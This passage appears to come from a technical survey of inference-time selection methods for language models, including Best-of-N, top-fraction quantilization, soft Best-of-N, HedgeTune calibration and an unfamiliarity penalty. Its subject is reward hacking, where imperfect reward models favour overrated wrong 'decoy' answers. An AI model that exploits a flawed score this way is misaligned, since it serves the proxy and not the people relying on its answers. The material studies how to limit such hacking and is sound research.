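No other method that works from samples and scores can do much better in the worst case. Sriraman and Block prove that for any such method there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M × ε_pw + E(M). Their construction uses a score that rates all answers equally, and so contains no information. Suppose that 1% of the base model's answers are good and the rest are equally bad. The pairwise error is about 1%, because nearly every pair is a true tie. Because probabilities must add up to 1, a method cannot more than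 double the probability of most answers. The good answers can all be among those whose probability it at most doubles, in which case it returns a good answer at most 2% of the time. A comparison policy that returns one 10% of the time then has a win rate at least 4 points higher.

Best-of-N with the right N matches this limit except for the logarithm. A second result shows that best-of-N also uses about as few samples as possible. If the score is perfect and only the top 1% of answers are good, any method needs about 390 samples to bring its regret below 1 point of win rate, because it first has to find a good answer.

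Both are worst-case results, so another rule can still beat tuned Best-of-N on a particular prompt. Best-of-N can also still get worse as N grows. The first term of its bound grows in proportion to N, and in the decoy example its win rate falls to 35% with unlimited samples, below the base model's 50%.

### The top-fraction rule

Sriraman and Block separate the number of samples from the strength of selection. The developer chooses a number M, and for each prompt the system does the following:

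1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Divide N by M and round up to get k.
3. Keep the k answers with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.
4. Return one of these k answers, chosen at random with equal chances.

If M is 10 and N is 1,000, the system picks one of the top 100 answers. If N is no larger than M, then k is 1 and the rule is the same as Best-of-N.

The density ratio never exceeds M, however large N is. Each of the N draws equals a given answer y with probability b(y), and the system returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/k. The probability of returning y is therefore at most N × b(y) / k. Since k is at least N/M, this is at most M × b(y).

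The rule comes from an optimisation problem like the one behind InferenceTimePessimism, but with a different penalty. The best policy maximises the average score minus R_max × E(M), where R_max is the highest possible score and E(M) here measures how far the policy itself exceeds the limit. Moving a unit of probability from one answer to another raises the average score by at most R_max, so exceeding the limit never improves the objective. The best policy therefore gives the top-scoring 1/M of the base model's answers M times their usual probability and gives the rest zero. With a weaker penalty, the solution can be more complicated.

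Leaving out constants, the regret of this rule is at most

E(M) + M × ε_pw + 1/N

Only the last term contains N, and it shrinks as N grows. It reflects the difference between the top share of a finite batch and the top share of all the answers that the base model could give. If the score were perfect, the rule's win rate would be exactly

1 - (k + 1) / (2(N + 1))

With M = 10, the win rate is 90.9% at N = 10 and 94.6% at N = 100, and it approaches 95% as N grows. Ten samples therefore give most of the benefit, and a developer who wants a much higher win rate has to raise M.

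Sriraman and Block prove only that the guarantee does not weaken as N grows, although they describe performance under the rule as monotone in N. The exact formula has small dips. With M = 10, going from 10 samples to 11 raises k from 1 to 2, so the system picks one of the best two of 11 instead of returning the best of 10. Even with a perfect score, this lowers the win rate from 90.9% to 87.5%. When the score is perfect, using only multiples of M for N avoids these dips.

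The guarantee also requires a very accurate score. If the score ranks one pair in ten in the wrong order, M × ε_pw is already 0.2 at M = 2. At that M, even a perfect score would raise the win rate only from 50% to 75%.

### Choosing the share to keep

With unlimited samples, the rule's success rate is the proportion of right answers in the fraction it keeps. In the decoy example, the top half contains all the decoys (1% of samples), all the right answers (30%) and some ordinary wrong answers (19%), so the rule picks a right answer 30/50, or 60%, of the time.

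| Share kept | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (M = 2) | 59% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Top 30% (M = 3.3) | 79% | 92% | 96% | 96.7% |
| Top 10% (M = 10) | 88% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Top 1% (M = 100) | 88% | 37% | 12% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 88% | 37% | 0% | 0% |

The share kept has to be small enough to exclude ordinary wrong answers but large enough not to consist mostly of decoys. The top 30% is almost ideal here and beats Best-of-N at its best N by 9 points. With the top 1%, success peaks at the same N as under Best-of-N and then falls to zero. The guarantee still holds in this case but is vacuous, because M × ε_pw is 1.3. Fixing M prevents the collapse only if M is small enough given the errors in the score.

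With the constants from the proof, the regret of the top-30% rule against a policy that is always right is at most 2 × M × ε_pw, or 8.6 points of win rate, so the rule is right at least 83% of the time. For the same example, the bound for InferenceTimePessimism guarantees only 7%. The pairwise error is small because it excludes the harmless errors that inflate the squared error.

The best share varies between prompts, just as the best β does for InferenceTimePessimism. On the harder prompt from the previous section, where 3% of answers are right and 1% are decoys, keeping the top 30% gives a right answer 10% of the time. The best single share for the two prompts is the top 4%, which gives a right answer 75% of the time on each. InferenceTimePessimism with its best single β has the same average success rate across the two prompts.

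Accepting any answer that scores at least 0.7 would do better on this pair of prompts, with success rates of 97% and 75%. But this works only because the reward model scores both prompts on the same scale. If it scored every answer to the harder prompt half a point higher, all of them would pass and success on that prompt would drop to 3%. The top-fraction rule uses only the order of answers within a prompt, so the shift would not affect it.

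Sriraman and Block report no experiments, so there are no measurements of the rule with real reward models. They expect Best-of-N to remain dominant where a guarantee for large N isn't needed, because their rule performs similarly but has a setting to tune. They also suggest that the rule may be too conservative in practice. Cobbe and colleagues tested a close relative, a vote among top-ranked maths solutions. The shares that worked best there may not carry over, because a vote can discard isolated wrong answers that a random choice would sometimes return.

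### Where chi-squared selection does worse

InferenceTimePessimism gives higher-scoring answers more weight even among those above its cut-off, while the top-fraction rule treats all the answers it keeps equally. Sriraman and Block prove that this can make the chi-squared rule's regret in win rate larger by any factor, even when each rule uses its best setting and has unlimited samples. The following example, with numbers chosen to fit their construction, has three kinds of answer:

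| Kind of answer | Share of base model's answers | Score | True quality | Returned by top 10% | Returned by chi-squared rule at its best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 91% |
| Worthless | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1% | 9% |

The score misranks only 0.2% of pairs. The top-fraction rule returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, because worthless answers make up 1% of those it keeps. The chi-squared rule gives each worthless answer ten times the weight of an excellent one, because it scores ten times as high. A smaller β shifts even more weight to the worthless answers, and a larger one lets in ordinary answers. The win rate is 94.1% for the top-fraction rule and 86.3% for the chi-squared rule. Always returning an excellent answer would achieve 95.1%, so the chi-squared rule's regret is about nine times as large.

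The chi-squared rule also does worse on average quality, at 0.91 against 0.99 for the top-fraction rule, so the gap is not due to measuring win rate. It arises because the score is numerically far off: excellent answers score 0.1 although their quality is 1. The score's average squared error is 0.31, which is too large for the regret guarantee of Huang and colleagues to give a useful bound. If the excellent answers scored 0.99 instead, the answers would be ranked in the same order, but the chi-squared rule would return worthless ones only about 1% of the time.

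The pairwise error can also be large when the squared error is small. Suppose that half of a base model's answers are almost equally good, and that the score adds random errors slightly larger than the differences between them. The squared error can be arbitrarily small, but the score misorders a quarter of the pairs within that group. The pairwise error is then at least 6%, which makes the top-fraction guarantee useless at M = 10. In practice this would do little harm, because the answers in that group are almost equally good.

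Best-of-N can therefore be suboptimal in one analysis and optimal in the other without contradiction, because the two sets of theorems start from different assumptions. The rare, overrated answers in Huang and colleagues' hard problems add little to the squared error, so a score can count as accurate by that measure and still lead Best-of-N to choose one of them. The pairwise error counts every reversed pair in full, so it rates the same score as inaccurate.

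Developers can estimate the pairwise error by asking people to compare pairs of the base model's answers. But estimating the squared error requires measuring true quality on a numerical scale, which is possible for right-or-wrong tasks but rarely for chat or creative writing.

### Rare disasters and other limits of win rate

A win rate measures how often an answer is better, but not by how much. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, an assistant gives 999 that are slightly better than the base model's and one containing a command that deletes the user's files. That one answer lowers the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But if its harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit of a slightly better answer, it outweighs all the improvements combined by about ten to one. Average quality would reflect this if someone had scored the harm realistically.

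Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection method can guarantee a small loss in average quality when quality has no upper limit, however small the pairwise error. In their construction, a group of answers all receive the same score, but a few are worthless and the rest are valuable. Making the valuable ones a million times more valuable multiplies the loss by a million without changing the pairwise error.

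Win rate therefore suits tasks such as chat and writing, where people can say which answer they prefer and no single answer can do great harm. Average quality suits tasks where the size of a gain or loss matters, as with a program's running time or the cost of a failed repair. For right-or-wrong tasks, the two measures rank selection rules the same way.

The main theorems compare the returned answer with a fresh sample from the base model, but benchmarks such as AlpacaEval often compare it with an answer from a different, stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend both guarantees to this case if the other model makes no answer more than L times as likely as the base model does. The terms for score errors then grow by a factor of L, and for the top-fraction rule the term 1/N becomes √(M/N). This rate is slower because many of the other model's answers might score close to the cut-off, where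 a small error in the cut-off could change many comparisons. With M = 10, reducing this term to 0.1 takes 1,000 samples instead of 10. A much stronger model may often write answers that the base model almost never produces, which would make L so large that the guarantee is useless.

### Quantilizers and the cost of selection

The same selection rule appeared a decade earlier, in work on AI agents that could cause harm by pursuing a goal too literally. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that uses it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's proposal, which was published in the 2016 workshop papers of AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n%, weighted by a base distribution such as how likely a person would be to take each action. In the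 top-fraction rule, the actions are answers, the base distribution is the language model and the reward model supplies the utility.

Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the utility function leaves out. The expected cost of an action from the top 10% is at most 10 times the expected cost of an action from the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. The reason is the cap on the density ratio. If no answer becomes more than M times as likely, then for any cost that is never negative,

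average cost of the returned answers ≤ M × average cost of the base model's answers

This bound holds for any score, even if nobody has identified the cost. It therefore covers disasters too rare to change a win rate much. If the base model returns a destructive command once in a million answers, the top 10% rule returns one at most once in 100,000 answers, even if the reward model gives such commands a perfect score. Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way.

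Best-of-N with N = 10 has the same bound on harm as the top 10% rule, because its density ratio is at most 10. In the decoy example, it returns a decoy 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the top 10% rule. Raising N to 1,000 raises Best-of-N's bound from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000, while the top 10% rule's bound stays at 10.

The bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If 5% of a base model's answers are harmful, half of the top 10% could be harmful. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a particular concern for agents that take many steps, because choosing from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base model. Drawing ten complete plans and choosing once from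 the top 10% would limit the factor to 10.

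## Setting the number of samples from a labelled test set

A developer with enough labelled answers to tune InferenceTimePessimism or the top-fraction rule could instead keep Best-of-N and tune N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a calibration method, HedgeTune, that does this and also tunes two softer versions of Best-of-N.

### Two softer versions of Best-of-N

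Soft Best-of-N draws N answers and picks one of them at random, favouring high scores. If the i-th answer scores r_i, the chance of picking it is

exp(θ × r_i) / Σ exp(θ × r_j)

where the sum runs over all N answers and θ is the strength of selection. At θ = 0 every answer has the same chance, so the result is the same as a single draw from the base model. As θ grows, the rule approaches Best-of-N. Four of the five authors of the HedgeTune paper had introduced the rule in an earlier paper.

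*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponential weights by maximising the average score plus 1/θ times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the choice is spread across the N answers. With unlimited samples, the rule becomes the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/θ. This penalty protects less well than a chi-squared penalty against rare, overrated answers.

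The strength does limit how far the rule can favour any one answer. With scores between 0 and 1, an answer gains most when it scores 1 and all the others score 0. Its density ratio is then

N / (1 + (N - 1) × exp(-θ))

This quantity is at most N, and at most exp(θ) however large N becomes. Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base model is at most the logarithm of this quantity. But exp(θ) grows quickly with θ and is already 403 at θ = 6.

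In the decoy example, where 30% of answers are right and score 0.7 while 1% are decoys that score 1.0, the results are:

| Strength θ | Success with N = 10 | Success with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 80% | 76% |
| 15 | 88% | 25% |
| No limit (Best-of-N) | 88% | 0% |

With unlimited samples, no strength θ does better than 76%. With ten samples, the best θ is about 15, and it beats plain Best-of-N by only a tenth of a percentage point. The same θ would be a bad choice with thousands of samples, so a developer has to tune it for the N the system will use.

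Aminian and colleagues find, in both theory and experiments, that softening helps most when the score is poor. To measure how poor a score is, they first convert scores and true quality to percentiles, so a score that ranks every answer correctly has no error. They then average the squared differences, giving large errors more weight as the strength of selection, θ, rises. At θ = 0 the measure is the ordinary average squared error, and for very large θ it is the largest squared error on any answer.

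Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which makes N random. For each prompt, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the one with the highest score. The developer sets only μ, which can take any positive value, whereas N has to be a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues also show that the rule gets nearly the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same average score. They therefore suggest it as a low-compute substitute for training the model with a KL penalty. It improves only slightly on Best-of-N, though, because the same calculation puts that method within about 0.023 nats of the minimum at every N.

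Best-of-Poisson also cannot return better answers on average than a well-tuned Best-of-N, because its expected true quality is a weighted average of what Best-of-N achieves at different values of N. In the decoy example, it peaks at 86%, with an average of about 11 samples, while Best-of-N peaks at 88%.

### How HedgeTune finds the peak

HedgeTune starts from a set of answers with both a score and a label for true quality. It replaces each score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the base model's answers that score lower. Let q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at percentile u. With N draws, the highest percentile is u with probability density N × u^(N - 1), so the expected true quality under Best-of-N is

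V(N) = ∫ q(u) × N × u^(N - 1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune treats N as a continuous number and looks for the point where the derivative is zero:

∫ q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N - 1) du = 0

It solves this numerically and rounds the answer to a whole number.

The factor 1 + N log u is negative for percentiles below exp(-1/N) and positive above it. At N = 10, this boundary is at the 90.5th percentile, so raising N slightly moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the peak, the true quality lost below the boundary equals the true quality gained above it.

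In the decoy example, q(u) is 1 between the 69th and 99th percentiles and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is zero at N = 9.996, so HedgeTune picks N = 10 and gets the full 88%.

For Soft Best-of-N, the best strength is where the average covariance between the candidates' true quality and their percentile reaches zero. The method computes this covariance within each batch, weighting each candidate by its chance of selection, and then averages over batches. While the average is positive, higher-ranked candidates tend to have higher true quality, and increasing the strength helps.

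Converting scores to percentiles changes Soft Best-of-N but not Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson, which use only the order of the answers. In the decoy example, decoys outscore right answers by 0.3, but their percentiles are only about 0.16 higher on average. Using percentiles raises Soft Best-of-N's best result with unlimited samples from 76% to 86%, at a strength of about 11.

HedgeTune needs a true-quality label for every answer in the calibration set, but it doesn't need access to the base model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a language-model judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every query. HedgeTune then finds the best N according to those labels, and it can't detect any flaws that the labelling model shares with the score.

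### Experiments with HedgeTune

The first test uses an invented profile in which true quality is proportional to u¹² × (1 - u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Quality rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. Average quality under Best-of-N is 0.19 with one sample, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune found the peak exactly for both Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Khalaf and colleagues found Soft Best-of-N much harder to tune. Their theorem about the shape of the curve does not cover it, and the standard estimates were numerically unstable.

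For the second test, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small Pythia model and scored them with a reward model. They treated these scores as the true quality and made a faulty score by reversing the order within the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries. A method succeeded if its chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. As N grew, Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson improved and then got worse. With only the top 5% reversed, Soft Best-of-N at its best strength did about 10% better than Best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

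This error is mild. With the top 5% reversed, Best-of-N with unlimited samples would still return a summary near the 95th percentile of true quality, whereas in the decoy example it returns a wrong answer every time.

The third test uses proxy reward models whose errors arise in training. It runs on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chat models, and follows Gao and colleagues in using an established reward model to measure true quality. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. For each of 800 prompts, each proxy then scored 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter base model.

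On some runs, quality rose and then fell under Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, and calibration found the peak for each method. Soft Best-of-N with a tuned strength reached the peak and stayed there as N grew. On runs where the proxy disagreed with true quality throughout, the best strength was zero, which means ignoring the proxy score. The experiment used true-quality scores for about 10 million answers, which is practical only because a model supplied them.

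*Whether or Where?* tunes N on one half of its data and evaluates the result on the other half, using 13 reward models, five sets of tasks and 32 stored answers per prompt. If the four top-scored answers in the tuning half were right less often than a random answer, the method capped N at the value that did best on that half. Otherwise it kept N = 32. On the evaluation half, the cap improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 combinations of task set and reward model. A rank-based version of Soft Best-of-N, with its strength tuned on the same data, gained 0.7 points, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

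Almost all of the gain came from six combinations, all on programming tasks, where the cap and the soft rule each gained 9.2 points. For three of the reward models in these combinations, accuracy fell as soon as a second sample was added, so the best N was 1. Tuning the strength of a simple rule can therefore matter a great deal on a few tasks and hardly at all on the rest. It seems to make little difference whether a developer tunes N or the softness.

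### The curve can turn more than once

HedgeTune looks for a single peak because of a theorem in the same paper. The theorem says that for any bounded true quality, the expected quality under Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. This is not correct as stated. Suppose that answers are

- right in the top 1% of scores,
- wrong from the 90th to the 99th percentile,
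- right from the 50th to the 90th percentile, and
- wrong below that.

Best-of-N succeeds if the highest percentile among the N draws falls in either of the two good bands. The chance of that is

0.9^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.99^N

The success rate is 41% with one sample and rises to 63% at N = 3. It then falls to 29% at N = 25, recovers to 63% at N = 100 and reaches 95% at N = 300. The success rate has two turning points, even though true quality is always 0 or 1 and every condition of the theorem holds.

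The gap is in the last step of the proof. The derivative of V(N) is an average of q(u) × (1/N + log u), and this product changes sign only once as u rises. Khalaf and colleagues then apply a classical result that averaging a function in this way cannot add sign changes as N varies. But it applies only if the function is the same at every N, and this product depends on N.

*Whether or Where?* proves a version that does hold. The curve of V(N) has no more turning points than q(u) itself, so a single peak in q(u) guarantees at most one peak in V(N). The reason is clearest from the effect of one more draw. The draw matters at percentile u only if the first N answers all rank below u and the new one ranks above it, which has probability u^N × (1 - u). In the counterexample, q(u) jumps up at the 50th percentile, down at the 90th and up again at the 99th, so the gain from one more draw is

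0.5 × 0.5^N - 0.1 × 0.9^N + 0.01 × 0.99^N

The first term dominates for N = 1 and 2, the second from N = 3 to 24, and the third from N = 25 onwards.

In this example, HedgeTune's equation has two solutions, at about N = 3.5 and N = 24.7, and a root-finding program could return either one. The second is the worst N of all, and neither gives a result close to the 95% available at N = 300.

Averaging over prompts can produce such profiles even if each prompt has only one peak. Suppose that on half the prompts the right answers lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and on the other half between the 99th and 99.99th. Success peaks at N = 3 on the easier prompts and at about N = 460 on the harder ones. Average success is 32% at N = 3, falls to 15% at N = 25 and rises to 47% at N = 460.

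A developer can easily avoid this problem by applying the counting formula from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* to the labels that HedgeTune already uses. The formula estimates V(N) for every N up to the number of stored answers per prompt, but not for larger N. The developer can then pick the N with the highest estimate.

### Choosing N from one label per prompt

The highest point on an estimated curve may be high by luck. HedgeTune does not measure this uncertainty, as Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. Their method measures it and needs only one labelled answer per prompt, which suits a company that has logged one answer and one piece of user feedback for each query. The SPLIT planner needs several labelled samples for each task.

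The method generates and scores extra answers to each prompt but does not label them. They show where the labelled answer ranks. If a share F of the extra answers score lower, and there are no ties, the labelled answer is

N × F^(N - 1)

times as likely under Best-of-N as in a single draw. Averaging the labels with these weights gives an estimate of accuracy at any N.

The estimate gets noisier as N grows, because fewer labels carry much weight. At N = 256, only answers in roughly the top 2% get a weight above 1. In experiments with 3,973 labelled prompts, the weighted labels at N = 256 carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with a second model that predicts whether each answer is right. They average its predictions over the answers that Best-of-N would pick, and use the weighted labels only to correct the prediction errors.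 The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise.

They use these estimates to choose N in two ways. The simpler one takes the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The other, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate N's gain over a single draw. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds are built to hold for all candidates at once, because separate 95% bounds would fail more than 5% of the time for whichever N happened to look best.

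Schweisthal and colleagues tested both on GSM8K with three base models and two reward models, choosing N from powers of 2 up to 256. They repeated the choice 100 times with different labelled answers and measured the result on separate test questions. The table shows the average gain over a single draw in percentage points, followed in brackets by how often the chosen N did worse than a single draw.

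| Reward model and base model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | 4.2 (0%) | 4.5 (0%) | 4.0 (0%) |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | -0.5 (100%) | -0.1 (53%) | -0.1 (12%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | -1.5 (100%) | -0.8 (73%) | -0.2 (14%) |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | 23.7 (0%) | 22.9 (0%) | 20.6 (0%) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 (0%) | 15.1 (0%) | 14.1 (0%) |
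| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | 3.1 (0%) | 2.9 (0%) | 2.2 (0%) |

With the better reward model, Skywork, more samples helped throughout, and every attempt to choose N carefully lost some of the gain. With OASST and Qwen3.5-4B, any N above 1 made the answers worse. Picking the N with the highest estimate led to a harmful choice 73% of the time, and Safe Improvement cut this to 14%.

In theory, the method does harm at most 5% of the time, but this holds only as the number of labelled prompts grows without limit. With about 4,000 prompts, the confidence intervals were too narrow at large N. For OASST and Qwen3.5-4B at N = 256, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 85% of the time. Allowing N = 512 as well raised the harm rate from 14% to 33%. A version without the prediction model had wider intervals and did harm only 1% of the time in this case, but with Skywork and Llama-3.2-3B it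 gained 8.9 points instead of 14.1. A developer who trusts the score may therefore prefer the N with the highest estimate, while one who suspects the score could do harm has reason to accept a smaller gain in exchange for more caution.

The promise also covers only average accuracy, not accuracy on each prompt.

### Certifying the whole curve

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, ask how many answers are needed for a band that contains, with 95% confidence, the true accuracy at every N up to some maximum K. The guarantee still holds if a developer looks at the whole curve before choosing N. If the band extends ε above and below its centre, the N where its lower edge is highest has a true accuracy within 2ε of the best.

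Their main example has 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with K = 64 and ε = 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. Generating 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, is enough for an unbiased estimate of the curve. A standard method of certifying it would take 192,000 answers, while theirs took 79,133.

The saving comes from sampling every question equally often. A method that samples questions at random has to allow for selecting too many easy or hard ones, and at N = 64, differences between questions account for about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is right. Because a benchmark is a fixed list, a method that samples every question equally often does not have to allow for this variance. Sarkar and Baichoo draw two separate batches of answers for each question in every round. They use how often the two batches disagree to estimate the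 random variation that remains within questions, and narrow the band accordingly.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of answers needed for a fixed list of M questions is

K/ε + min(M, 1/ε²) + S/ε²

where S adds up the variation within questions along the curve. In the example the three terms are 2,048, 100 and 2,628.

The first term reflects the sampling needed to rule out decoys. Suppose that an answer with the highest possible score turns up once in about 700 draws and is wrong on questions where every other answer is right. With 64 draws, it would appear and win about 9% of the time, which is more than the full width of the band. A method can rule this out only by generating enough answers to have a good chance of seeing a decoy. Sarkar and Baichoo prove that every valid method must do this much sampling, even on benchmarks with no decoys.

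Only answers that the system selects at some point need labels. As the system draws answers one after another, the selected answer changes only when a new one scores higher than all earlier ones. The k-th answer does so with probability 1/k, so a batch of 64 answers needs about five labels on average.

On 185 stored sets of scores, the method used about a quarter fewer answers than the most efficient certified alternative for K = 64, and about half as many for K = 1,024. Its bands contained the true curve in all 3,255 runs. The bootstrap, a common shortcut that estimates uncertainty by resampling the stored answers, missed the curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly more than the intended 5%.

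However, a band this wide gives only rough guidance for choosing N. It guarantees a choice within about 6 points of the best accuracy, but on half of the 185 curves accuracy was already within 3 points of its maximum by N = 10. The certificate can rule out a serious fall in accuracy at large N, but it will rarely locate the peak. Halving ε would roughly quadruple the last term of the cost.

### When new prompts differ from the labelled ones

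A certificate for a fixed list covers only the questions on that list. To cover new questions from the same source, a method has to sample questions at random and account for the differences between them. The amount of data needed then grows like K/ε², which is about 65,000 in the MMLU-Pro example, compared with about 4,800 for the fixed list on the same rough scale. Safe Improvement aims to cover new prompts, but assumes they come from the same population as the labelled ones.

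If the test prompts don't resemble the ones users send, even a carefully chosen N can do worse than a single draw. In the decoy example, calibration gives N = 10 and a success rate of 88%. If users move to prompts where 30% of answers are still right but decoys make up 15% instead of 1%, success at N = 10 falls to 19%, below the 30% of a single draw. An N that is too small for users' prompts misses possible gains. On the harder prompt from earlier sections, N = 10 succeeds only half as often as N = 46.

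The best N can also change when the prompts stay the same. In a controlled test in *Whether or Where?*, Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems in different input formats. With both the question and the answer as input, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and did not fall significantly afterwards. With the answer alone, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat layout moved the peak to N = 96, so the missing question was only part of the cause. A developer who changes the reward model's input format should therefore calibrate again, as after a change of base model.

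Even without any such change, the same N has to be used for every prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues leave choosing a separate N for each prompt to future work. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues adapts to each prompt and needs no labels, but it assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers form two distinguishable groups. Scores alone can be a poor guide to where capping N would help. In the tests on 13 reward models, the spread of the top scores predicted this no better than chance, while the labelled check on the top four answers was almost always right.

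## Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

The score-based rules in the previous sections treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one is very unlike what the base model normally writes. Caution (Yu et al., ICLR 2026) lowers the score of the unusual answer, on the assumption that reward models are least reliable on atypical answers. It adjusts each answer's score separately, whereas InferenceTimePessimism limits the whole output distribution.

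### Measuring unfamiliarity

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and refines them through a series of layers before it produces a score. To set up caution, a developer samples answers from the base model and trains a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's features at one of these layers. The reward model stays fixed. Training the predictor requires prompts, but no labels for whether the answers are right or wrong.

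The predictor becomes accurate on the kinds of answer it saw in training and tends to make larger errors on others. The unfamiliarity of an answer y is the squared distance between the predicted features, P(y), and the actual ones, T(y):

g(y) = ‖P(y) - T(y)‖²

The system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest value of

r(y) - γ × g(y)

where γ is the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0, the rule is plain Best-of-N. Computing the penalty takes roughly as much work as computing the score.

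The idea comes from random network distillation, a reinforcement learning technique in which a predictor learns to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. An agent earns extra reward for reaching situations where the predictor's error is large, and this "curiosity" encourages it to explore. Caution uses the same kind of error as a penalty, which lowers an answer's score when the error is large.

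### How large the penalty has to be

In the decoy example, right answers (30%) score 0.7, decoys (1%) score 1.0 and ordinary wrong answers score 0.2. Suppose decoys have an unfamiliarity of 1 and all other answers 0. Any γ above 0.3 then lowers the decoys' scores below those of the right answers, and the system succeeds whenever it draws at least one right answer. The chance of success is 1 - 0.7^N, as with a perfect checker. It is 97% at N = 10 and almost 100% at N = 64, compared with 53% for plain Best-of-N at N = 64.

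The same γ also works on the harder prompt from earlier sections, where only 3% of answers are right. The success rate is 75% at N = 46 and 95% at N = 100, while plain Best-of-N never exceeds 48%.

Right answers may look unusual too. If their unfamiliarity is h, they beat both the decoys and the ordinary wrong answers only when

0.3 / (1 - h) < γ < 0.5 / h

If γ is below this range, decoys still score highest, and if it is above, ordinary wrong answers do. With h = 0.4, any γ between 0.5 and 1.25 works. The range disappears at h = 0.625, so no penalty works if right answers look more than about five eighths as strange as decoys. With h = 0.7 and γ = 1.5, for example, the system returns a right answer only if the batch contains no ordinary wrong ones, which happens in fewer than one in 100,000 batches of ten draws.

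Some decoys may also look familiar. Suppose one in ten has an unfamiliarity of 0, and so do right answers. With γ above 0.3, the chance of success is 0.999^N - 0.699^N, which peaks at 98% at N = 16, falls to 37% at N = 1,000 and approaches zero as N grows further. Caution puts no fixed cap on the density ratio, so it only delays the decline unless the penalty catches every kind of decoy.

### Results on three benchmarks

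Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and a version of the OASST reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model. They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 examples, all based on GSM8K training questions. They then tested budgets of 1 to 512 samples on new GSM8K questions, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical.

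The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score and unfamiliarity (caution) | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Unfamiliarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution beat plain Best-of-N by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512, and by 3.3 points when each method used its best N. The second comparison is fairer because a developer could tune N. The paper describes accuracy under caution as rising with N throughout, but in its own figures it fell 1.5 points from its peak.

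On the other two benchmarks, caution reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. At N = 512, it scored 1.4 points lower on MATH-500 and 6.3 points lower on BigBench-Hard than plain Best-of-N at its best N. Someone with enough labelled answers to tune N on these tasks would therefore get better results from plain Best-of-N than from caution with 512 samples.

In these experiments, Yu and colleagues used a variant of the subtraction formula. They put the scores and unfamiliarity values on a common scale, then combined them with weights that add up to 1. The paper gives the weight on unfamiliarity as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. The value 0.8 fits the results much better, because a separate GSM8K test ended at 81.0% with that weight and 72.5% with 0.2. A weight of 0.8 corresponds to γ = 4, so unfamiliarity counted four times as much as the score.

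### Why familiarity alone can do better

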